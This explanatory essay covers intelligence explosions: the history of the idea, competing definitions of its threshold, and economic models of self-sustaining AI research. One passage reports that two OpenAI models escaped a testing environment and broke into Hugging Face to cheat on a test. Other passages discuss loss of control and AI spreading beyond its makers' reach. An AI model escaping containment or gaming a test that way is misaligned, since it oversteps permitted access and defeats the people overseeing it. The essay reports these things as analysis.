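# The threshold of an intelligence explosion and whether it is being crossed

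## What an intelligence explosion is and where the idea came from

An intelligence explosion is a sustained acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from AI's own contribution to AI research. AI systems help to build better AI systems, which speed up the next round, until progress is much faster than before. The underlying process is called recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term that writers define more or less strictly. The philosopher Toby Ord applies it to everything from a laboratory where people still do almost all the work to one where AI does all of it. His *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) even includes cases where the gains soon stop. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term in *When AI builds itself* (2026) for a system that designs and develops its own successor autonomously. The broad sense is more useful,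 with "full RSI" for the version that needs no human researchers. In the broad sense, RSI can continue for years without an explosion.

### The argument of 1965

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument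 takes up one paragraph of a long monograph that is mostly about memory and meaning in the brain.

Good briefly answered two objections. The first came from a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment, so the idea included both machines that build successors and machines that upgrade themselves from the start. The second objection was that building a machine with ordinary human intelligence would be pointless because it is easier to produce human brains by having children. He replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. This is a large claim about how little more it would take to go far beyond human intelligence, and he gave no calculation to support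 it.

He also thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His guess that such a machine would be a very large artificial neural net has held up much better.

The philosopher David Chalmers later analyzed Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He used AI+ to mean a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ to mean one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He got from AI+ to AI++ through a chain in which AI₁ creates a significantly more intelligent AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on until the gains add up. The chain works only if each step makes the next at least as easy, a premise Good left unstated. Chalmers called this premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

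A series of "ever better machines" is an intelligence explosion only if the gains do not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the level after a hundred generations is nearly 14,000 times where it began. Chalmers gave an example of diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in that series is still better than the one that designed it, but however long the series runs, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

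Chalmers saw that the thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. Another problem is measurement, since an argument that succeeds on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore replaced "intelligence" with any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. If better programmers can write still better programmers, that capacity will grow, and the open question is which other abilities will grow with it. He also noted that an ultraintelligent machine might be enough to set off an explosion without being necessary for one. A system well below human level could start the process if it could improve itself, although he thought it far from obvious that any such system exists.

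What the argument of 1965 lacks altogether is a clock. A sequence of ever better machines could take a week or several centuries.

### From "explosion" to "singularity"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, added a timescale to the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it will create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas people can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster, and he expected machines to outpace people in a similar way. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

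Vinge called the event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This is mainly a claim about the limits of prediction. He described science fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully. The term was older than Vinge's use of it. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled John von Neumann saying that accelerating technology was approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas Vinge insisted on superhuman intellect, which could come from sources such as computers or enhanced humans.

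Academics mostly left the idea alone for decades, which Chalmers thought was a shame. The philosopher Thorstad lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among its later defenders.

Mathematicians define a singularity much more precisely, as a point in finite time at which a modelled quantity grows without limit. The quantity's graph rises towards a vertical line, called an asymptote, but never crosses it. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", but an exponential curve has no such point because its value is finite on every date.

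Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on self-improving AI, that describes a process with an asymptote. Yudkowsky supposes that computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit within four years. Chalmers points out that physics rules out the literal version, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in it either. Something missing from the model must take over before the date of the asymptote.

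The two meanings describe events that could happen separately. Technology could advance beyond human understanding along a curve with no asymptote. Growth that was heading for an asymptote could also stop early, for example because of a chip shortage, and leave the world quite recognisable.

### How people make and improve an AI model today

A present-day AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly runs data through the network and changes the numbers to improve its output. A language model first learns to predict huge quantities of text. Post-training then refines it for particular kinds of work, and gains in capability increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's international scientific review. One important method of post-training uses problems whose answers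 a program can check. Salvaggio (2026) explains in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the model writes out text leading to an answer, and when the answer is right, further training makes that kind of text more likely. This method works especially well for mathematics and code.

Progress has come from more computing power, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, a digest of the same review on the law blog Inside Privacy, adds that the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in 2025. Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of computing yields. Researchers find them largely by trial and error, which also takes computing power, known as experiment compute. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network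 design behind current models, come years apart. In between, according to Anthropic, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

One trip round this process runs roughly as follows.

1. Researchers choose a question and decide what would count as an answer.
2. Engineers write the code for the experiment and for the machinery that runs it.
3. The experiment runs, using up computing power.
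4. Researchers judge the result and keep the change, drop it or try a variant.
5. The company trains a new model with the changes that survived, tests it and puts it to work.

The process becomes a loop when the model from step 5 does some of the work in steps 2 to 4 for its successor. This already happens at Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Claude can also run a well-specified experiment at least as well as skilled people. Humans still do most of the work of choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. The generation time is the time it takes to get from one system to the successor it helped to build.

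AI labour has an advantage over human labour because it can be copied. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) estimates that training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it. A company that had trained one good automated researcher could therefore run many copies of it at once.

What improves here is a company, including its staff, chips, code and models, which doesn't look much like a machine redesigning itself. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Automating a step requires a signal that can stand in for human judgement, such as a test that code passes or fails. No comparable signal exists for deciding which question deserves the next month of work, and improvement on checkable tasks does not show that models are getting better at that decision. Anthropic replies that most progress is incremental, the kind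 of work its models now do well, so the gains from speeding up this part alone would still compound. But speeding up one step helps only until people become the slow part of another, and the company also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown.

### Levels, rates and kinds of growth

The word "explosion" refers to how fast AI capabilities rise, not the level they have reached at a given moment. Machines beat the best humans at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, and, as Hastings-Woodhouse observes, they could go on overtaking people in one field after another without any explosion.

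Time horizons show the difference between levels and rates. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Anthropic reports levels of about four minutes for a Claude model of March 2024, an hour and a half for one a year later and twelve hours for one a year after that. The company also says the rate has risen, with the horizon now doubling roughly every four months instead of every seven. That is an acceleration factor (the present rate divided by the earlier one) of 1.75. The three levels alone would suggest a slowdown, because they rise about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. The case for acceleration has to rest on the longer trend across many models.

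A shorter doubling time does not necessarily mean an explosion. If it stays at four months, growth is still exponential, only steeper. In linear growth a quantity gains the same amount in every period, and in exponential growth it gains the same percentage. When the percentage keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential. The table follows three quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 after two years. The last column shows the ever quicker doublings from Yudkowsky's essay.

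| Years | Linear (adds 0.5 a year) | Exponential (doubles every 2 years) | Faster than exponential (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

After one year the explosive curve is the lowest of the three, and with any noise in the measurements, nobody could tell them apart until well into the third year. Faster-than-exponential growth doesn't always end at an asymptote. Ord describes curves that grow faster than any exponential but still have a finite value on every date.

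People who talk about an intelligence explosion may therefore mean different events. For Good, it starts with a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything. A 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, asked about a feedback loop that makes technological progress in general more than ten times faster in under five years, and 53 per cent of respondents gave it at least an even chance. The loop at AI companies is already running, though people are still involved in several of its steps. At what point in this loop does an explosion begin?

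## Five things the threshold could mean

People who write about AI place the start of an intelligence explosion at different points in this loop. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. He thought writers were conflating events that would probably, but not necessarily, happen in parallel. Some of the nine barely resemble each other, and in one the singularity is the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Most current claims about a threshold use one of five meanings.

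1. Capability threshold: AI can do all of AI research as well as the best human researchers.
2. Self-sustaining threshold: AI progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of chips and human researchers stopped growing.
3. Speed threshold: AI progress runs at a stated multiple of its earlier rate, such as twice.
4. Prediction threshold: people can no longer usefully foresee what comes next.
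5. Control threshold: people can no longer stop or steer the process.

### Who uses which definition

Good's ultraintelligent machine lies well beyond the capability threshold, since it outperforms everyone at everything. Anthropic's standard, a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, is closer to it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact version, which is whether AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Cost matters because a system that matched a good researcher but was a hundred times as expensive to run would change very little. The paper also separates ability from use. A company could own such a system and still employ human researchers, because of regulation or because it is slow to change, so AI could cross the capability threshold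 without much changing inside the laboratory.

Cunningham and colleagues, who are mostly economists, care more about the self-sustaining threshold. They avoid RSI as a technical term because people use it in too many ways. Two of them sort these uses in a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply RSI to any feedback from models to better models. Nathan Lambert, another researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Anthropic reserves it for full autonomy.

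The condition about chips and researchers is there because AI companies keep buying more chips and hiring more researchers, so fast progress alone doesn't show that AI is driving it. The condition also makes the threshold hard to observe, because no company will freeze its spending to test for it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate very roughly that a one-unit gain in model capability now raises research productivity by about 9 per cent, whereas self-sustaining acceleration would need 15 per cent.

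A speed threshold needs a multiple, a measure of progress and a reference period. To mark an intelligence explosion, it also needs a reason to think AI caused the speed-up. Some AI companies include such thresholds in their safety policies.

The most prominent recent definition is also about speed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that compresses years of advances into months or less. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Their definition fits both two years of progress in eleven months, which is barely more than a doubling of speed, and ten years in one month, which is a 120-fold speed-up. Their worked example stops at a tenfold speed-up, at which a year's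 progress takes about five weeks. They concede that the term is tricky to define precisely and leave that for future work.

Chan and colleagues use "threshold" for an earlier point, the productivity gain from AI that would trigger the explosion. They treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion driven by software alone. In their view, today's systems have not reached the trigger, though newer ones are probably getting close. The explosion can come well over a year after the trigger. In the worked example, which assumes full automation from the start, the tenfold speed-up takes about 17 months. News coverage did not distinguish the trigger from the explosion. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were edging closer to the threshold of "recursive self improvement".

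Cunningham and colleagues, in a paper dated the same month, define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Physical limits rule out this kind of mathematical singularity, but the explosion that Chan and colleagues describe could happen.

The prediction threshold, which comes from Vinge, is the point beyond which people can no longer forecast what will happen. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a lightly revised version of his symposium paper, he expected the event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who set it off. Without superhuman intelligence, he thought, fast progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". This definition is weak because it depends on who is predicting what, and how far ahead. An engineer may be able to forecast next year's chips when nobody can forecast what jobs will exist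 in ten years.

Losing the ability to predict events is different from losing the ability to control them, although writers often merge the two. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's description of a "singular point" on a watershed, where an imperceptible deviation decides which of two valleys we descend into. The essay concludes that people need to act before the singularity passes beyond human influence. On Maxwell's ridge, a slight push can still change the outcome even though nobody can predict it. Halfway down the slope, the direction is clear, but changing it takes a great deal of force.

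### Three laboratories

The choice of definition matters because progress can cross some of the five thresholds without crossing others. Three hypothetical laboratories illustrate this for the capability, self-sustaining and speed thresholds.

In the first laboratory, AI is good at only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing cost of a new model, and researchers have been halving the cost of both every year. AI then triples the rate of progress on one process, so its cost falls eightfold a year, but doesn't help with the other. Overall progress rises at first from one halving a year to two, the average of one and three. It then slows because the improved process makes up less and less of the total cost. After a year the overall pace is 1.4 times the old one, after two years it is 1.12 times, and after three years it is almost back to the old pace.

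Cunningham and colleagues think that something like this is likely, because AI will help more with some parts of model-building than with others. They call a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", and in their version progress may meet the self-sustaining condition for a while and then stop meeting it. A low ceiling on improvement can also end a spurt. If the code that runs a model's arithmetic already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency, better code can at most double that efficiency.

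The second laboratory automates everything. Before that, its software efficiency was doubling every 4.5 months, a recent estimate that Chan and colleagues use for the real rate. They also calculate that a single AI developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Suppose the laboratory's stock of chips is fixed and this workforce achieves the next doubling in one month. Each later doubling takes 50 per cent longer than the one before, because the easy discoveries are made first, even though the AI researchers keep improving. The first five doublings then take 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1 months, so about eight months after full automation the laboratory is progressing more slowly than it did when people ran it.

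Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues quote this as an example of a mistake, because even full automation would not cause an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. Whether it does is an empirical question. In fields such as agriculture and drug development, steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

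The third laboratory's acceleration is only just self-sustaining. With no new chips or staff, each doubling of efficiency takes 99 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, a doubling still takes about 4.1 months three years later. Nobody would notice this change, because researchers already disagree by far more about the recent pace. Cunningham and colleagues list two published estimates of progress across the whole training process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, which correspond to doublings every 6.6 months and every 3.6 months.

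The third laboratory needs almost 19 years to double its original pace. By then efficiency would have doubled 69 times, a factor of about 600 billion billion, but it would surely have run into some limit first. Under the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and the pace doubles in under ten months.

| Laboratory | Capability threshold | Self-sustaining threshold | Speed threshold (twice the old rate) |
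|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up half the work | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed at the start, then lost |
| Full automation, diminishing returns | Crossed | Not crossed | Crossed for about five months |
| Each doubling takes 99 per cent as long | Not necessarily crossed | Crossed | Not for 19 years, if ever |

Prediction and control can fail in any of these laboratories, or in none. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low level. People pay little attention to differences below the human range, so they see almost no progress until the machine passes through that range and exceeds it. This takes everyone by surprise even though nothing has accelerated. Control doesn't depend on acceleration either. A system that spread to computers its makers could not reach would be just as hard to stop if AI progress had been slow for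 years, and a system that improved much faster might still have a working off switch.

### Is "threshold" a word like "heap"?

"Threshold" suggests a sharp line, which is misleading for some of the five meanings. Those meanings are vague in the sense philosophers apply to words like "heap". If you remove grains of sand from a heap one at a time, eventually there is no heap, but no single grain makes the difference.

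The self-sustaining threshold is the sharpest. In a mathematical model with fixed inputs, each doubling takes either less or more time than the last, and there is an exact boundary between the two cases. Researchers can't say with confidence which side of it AI companies are on, but better data could settle that. The capability threshold is vague, because AI takes over research task by task and there is no exact list of who counts among "the best people". Speed increases by degrees, so someone has to choose which multiple counts as the threshold. Foresight also fades gradually. The loss of control could have a sharp threshold and still go unnoticed, if nobody recognised the last good chance to stop.

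Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the gradual view in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit". He argued that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve". This is true of exponential growth. Any stretch of an exponential curve has the same shape as any other once it is rescaled, so no point on it is special. Yet the essay opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An exponential curve has no such horizon, so if Altman had a real boundary in mind, it must lie in something other than the curve, and he did not identify it.

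One remedy is to stipulate a cutoff, as the law does when it sets adulthood at eighteen even though people mature gradually. An agreed cutoff ends the argument about the word and gives everyone the same test. A government or company can then attach duties to it.

Even if everyone agreed that the threshold is twice the earlier rate, judged by METR's time horizons, they could still disagree about whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's figures put the recent doubling time at four months, which gives an acceleration of 1.75. Chan and colleagues put it at about three months, which gives 2.3. These two summaries of the same measurements fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and neither shows how much of the change AI caused. Crossing the threshold also need not change anything important. A laboratory at 1.9 times the old pace is in much the same situation as one at 2.1, and the first of the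 invented laboratories reached a factor of two and then fell back.

### Who has said that it has happened

Two people who seem to disagree about the singularity may only be defining the word differently. Replacing the word with each person's definition shows whether they still disagree.

Altman's essay borrows the term "event horizon" from physics, where it means the boundary around a black hole that nothing inside can recross. Nobody outside can see past the boundary either, so the metaphor fits both the control threshold and the prediction threshold. Most of the essay is milder than the metaphor. Altman called the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which was correct in the broad sense of RSI, and added that this was not the same as a system updating its own code completely autonomously.

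In July 2026 he went further and said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He left the term undefined, so journalists defined it themselves. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) defines it as AI that surpasses humans. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) defines it as AI that can improve itself, with rapid progress that may be hard to control. The second definition is much easier to meet.

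The remark came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated testing environment. They had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity. In his view, a singularity requires that people lose control of AI and that AI set its own goals and sustain itself. The models were still pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jackson's reply is a good one if Altman meant the control threshold, but it is irrelevant if Altman meant only that AI now helps to improve AI.

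Some of the disagreement remains even when people define the threshold the same way. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports on two South African experts who accepted the same test but reached opposite conclusions.

Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes Altman as saying in December that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". In July he had said it was already in the singularity, so he either contradicted himself or changed what he meant by the term. A change of meaning seems more likely. In the December interview he also described "full RSI" as a button that people had yet to push, and he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong when they did. He was in effect asking governments to keep the world from crossing Vinge's threshold, since he wanted limits on how far AI may surpass people so that "we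 can still understand and make good predictions about the future".

Musk has been even less consistent. LaPresse (2026) reported that in January 2026 he said "we have entered the technological singularity" and called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", which describes the control threshold. But he pointed to exponential growth from algorithms, chips and data together. That growth doesn't show that people have lost control, or that progress could sustain itself without more chips.

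Weeks later, Musk was talking about a social network on which AI agents post messages to each other. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, quotes him as calling it "Just the very early stages of the singularity." A point of no return has no early stages, so he was already using the word in a different sense. By August he had changed its meaning again. The round-up in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes him as saying, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." Being superhuman at many things falls short of the capability threshold, which requires AI to do all of AI research.

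Electrek (2026), a news site often critical of Musk, points out that he predicted artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people in every area) for 2025 and then moved the date to 2026. That is a reason to distrust his forecasts. The problem with his claims about the present is that their meaning changes too often for anyone to check them.

Other leaders in the field have been more guarded. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the world was in the "foothills of the singularity", according to Axios, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "the AI exponential". The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the word "singularity", uses it for a merger of human and artificial intelligence that he expects by 2045, a prediction that the other claims neither support nor undermine.

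In June 2026, Anthropic wrote of full RSI, "We are not there yet." This does not contradict Altman's claim of larval self-improvement or Musk's observation that AI is superhuman at many things. It would contradict Altman's July statement only if he meant full autonomy, and his December remarks suggest he did not think AI had got that far. Anthropic thinks efficiency gains will probably keep compounding while people still set the direction of research. In that case, AI progress could pass a speed threshold years before AI passed the capability threshold.

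Two months after Altman said that we were in the singularity, his chief scientist, Pachocki, put his name to the September paper's statement that AI had not yet reached the trigger for an intelligence explosion. The two disagree if both meant self-sustaining acceleration, but they may both be right if Altman meant something weaker.

The claims about control contradict each other even when their definitions are spelled out. If the world passed a point of no return by January 2026, as Musk said, Altman's limits come too late, and so does Anthropic's proposal that developers have the option to slow down or pause together. Anthropic expects it would use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The evidence so far is against Musk's claim, since people still choose the research goals at these companies and OpenAI could switch off its escaped models.

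A better argument for his side starts from competition, and Vinge made it in 1993. Advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages, he wrote, that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". If he was right, the chance to stop had gone before anyone built a language model, regardless of how fast AI was progressing or how capable it was. But Vinge thought that people, because they were starting the process, still had some freedom to choose its initial conditions and might be able to steer it. The usual talk of a point of no return doesn't distinguish between losing the ability to stop the process and losing the ability to steer it.

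## When progress becomes self-sustaining

Two opposing effects determine whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and no new human researchers. Better AI adds to the research effort, but each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Economists had an equation for this kind of research long before anyone applied it to AI.

### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 of how research turns into better technology, and several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it. In the notation that Ord uses, its central equation is:

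rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The other two Greek letters represent effects that slow progress.

The first brake, λ (lambda), measures duplicated effort and is at most 1. Researchers working at the same time repeat each other's experiments and have to coordinate, so doubling their number usually makes progress less than twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers get results only 1.4 times as fast.

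The second brake, β (beta), is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. If β is 0.5, then once technology is four times as good, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth they used to.

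With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth therefore falls towards zero. Jones attributed the long run of exponential growth in technology to exponential growth in the population, and with it the number of researchers.

AI matters here because better software can enlarge the workforce. Suppose AI does all the research and A stands for its efficiency. The amount of AI labour is then computing power, C, multiplied by A, because a model that needs half as much computing lets the same chips run twice as many copies. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

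rate of progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips stays the same, everything in front of A is a constant, k, and the equation becomes rate = k × A^p, where the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. Growth is exponential when p = 1, faster than exponential when p is above 1, and slower when p is below 1. The self-sustaining threshold is therefore λ = β. When λ is greater than β, the labour that each improvement adds outweighs the difficulty it adds.

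Suppose β is 0.6. If AI researchers never duplicate each other's work, λ is 1 and p is 1.4, well above the threshold. If they duplicate so much work that λ is 0.5, p is 0.9 and progress slows down. Buying more chips raises k, which makes everything faster but does not change p.

Most empirical work instead estimates the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. In the equation, r = λ/β, so p − 1 = β × (r − 1). This means p and r pass 1 together but otherwise differ. If there is no duplication, an r of 3 corresponds to a p of about 1.67.

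Some papers, including Ord's, use the letter r for the exponent p, which can lead to a large error. With returns to research of 3 and no duplication, each doubling of efficiency takes 63 per cent as long as the last. A reader who mistook that 3 for the exponent would conclude that each doubling takes 25 per cent as long.

Ord also points out that the AI researchers in this version of the model become cheaper to run, and therefore more numerous, but not more intelligent, so he calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since a real company could also use the effort to make its AI researchers more intelligent.

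### A threshold that is exact and hard to see

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the condition with imaginary AI systems that write papers. At first the available chips can run one system, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, or 4.5 months' work for four systems, and progress gradually dies out. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two systems finish it in six weeks, and each later doubling is quicker than the one before.

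Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, the number of papers needed per doubling triples each time while the workforce only doubles, which gives an r of about 0.6. In the second, the number of papers rises by half each time while the workforce still doubles, which gives an r of about 1.7.

The same can be done with p directly. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next four take the times shown below.

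| Growth exponent p | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 46 months |
| 1.05 | 12 | 11.6 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 56 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 12 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 81 |

The rows for 1.05 and 0.95 lie on opposite sides of the threshold. At 1.05 progress speeds up for as long as the equation holds, while at 0.95 it slows down forever. After two years, however, efficiency has risen 4.1-fold in the first case and 3.9-fold in the second. No existing measurement is precise enough to distinguish these, since published estimates of a single year's progress differ by far more.

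The difference would be obvious within a few years if p were further from 1. In Chan and colleagues' central estimates, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, which makes p about 1.4.

Progress below the threshold can still be fast for a while, as in the invented laboratory that automated everything. In a similar case from Forethought, the first doubling after full automation takes one month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, yet AI software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. If r is 3, the second doubling takes 19 days, the third 12 and the fourth less than eight.

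### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky has compared self-improvement with a nuclear pile, the stack of uranium and graphite in which Enrico Fermi's team started the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes 0.9994 further splits on average, the reaction dies away. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its activity doubled about every two minutes. The last layer of the pile was much like the layers below it, but adding it made the reaction self-sustaining. Yudkowsky thought that one more ordinary improvement might do the same for an AI's self-improvement.

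The equation supports the comparison on this point, and Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences develops it more fully in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). He defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It divides the boost that a gain in capability gives to later research by the rate at which research gets harder. In the simple equation above, this number is λ/β, or r. A company can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration, because amplification starts from nothing and builds up slowly. It can also make very fast progress below 1 by spending a lot.

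The threshold in AI research determines whether the pace of progress multiplies or dies away, and capability keeps rising in both cases. A nuclear chain reaction below its threshold dies out, whereas AI research would keep improving AI at a falling percentage rate. Exactly at the threshold, a chain reaction holds steady, while AI capability grows exponentially. A chain reaction slightly above its threshold grows only exponentially, which for AI would be the borderline case.

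Fermi's pile also had enough uranium to last the experiment, whereas research uses up its easy ideas as it goes, so the reproduction number of research can fall over time. In Burtsev's model, a system's reproduction number always drops back below 1 before the system reaches the limit of what its research methods can deliver. A new architecture or scientific advance could raise that limit. So even if AI research has crossed the threshold, it may not stay above it.

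Fermi's team had a single pile and could forecast when it would go critical by counting its neutrons as they built it. It is less clear what to measure in AI, because companies learn from each other, hire each other's staff and use some of the same tools. Suppose that a unit of gain at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further gain there and 0.4 units at the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so testing one company at a time would miss that they had crossed the threshold.

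### Estimating the returns to research

Analysts can estimate r before research is automated, because human effort enters the equation in the same way as automated effort. They divide the recent growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency has been growing faster than effort, r is above 1.

Forethought collects such estimates from several fields. It treats as most relevant an estimate for image recognition between 2012 and 2022 by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the industry. The central value for r is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central values for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for reducing the data a game-playing AI needs to learn, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical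 improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which gives 4. They advise particular caution about this last estimate.

They then adjust their estimate of r. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains made after training, such as better prompts and tools, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Entirely new capabilities, which a measure of efficiency on old tasks leaves out, might double it again. These adjustments bring their best guess to between 1 and 4. Finally, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical progress took place while researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments, and a software explosion would have to happen without that growth.

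The final range includes values above and below 1, so it doesn't settle the question. It is also less empirical than it looks, because the measurements mostly cover image recognition and chess, and the size of each adjustment is a judgement that no data set directly supports. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this and conclude that an explosion after full automation is "at least decently likely".

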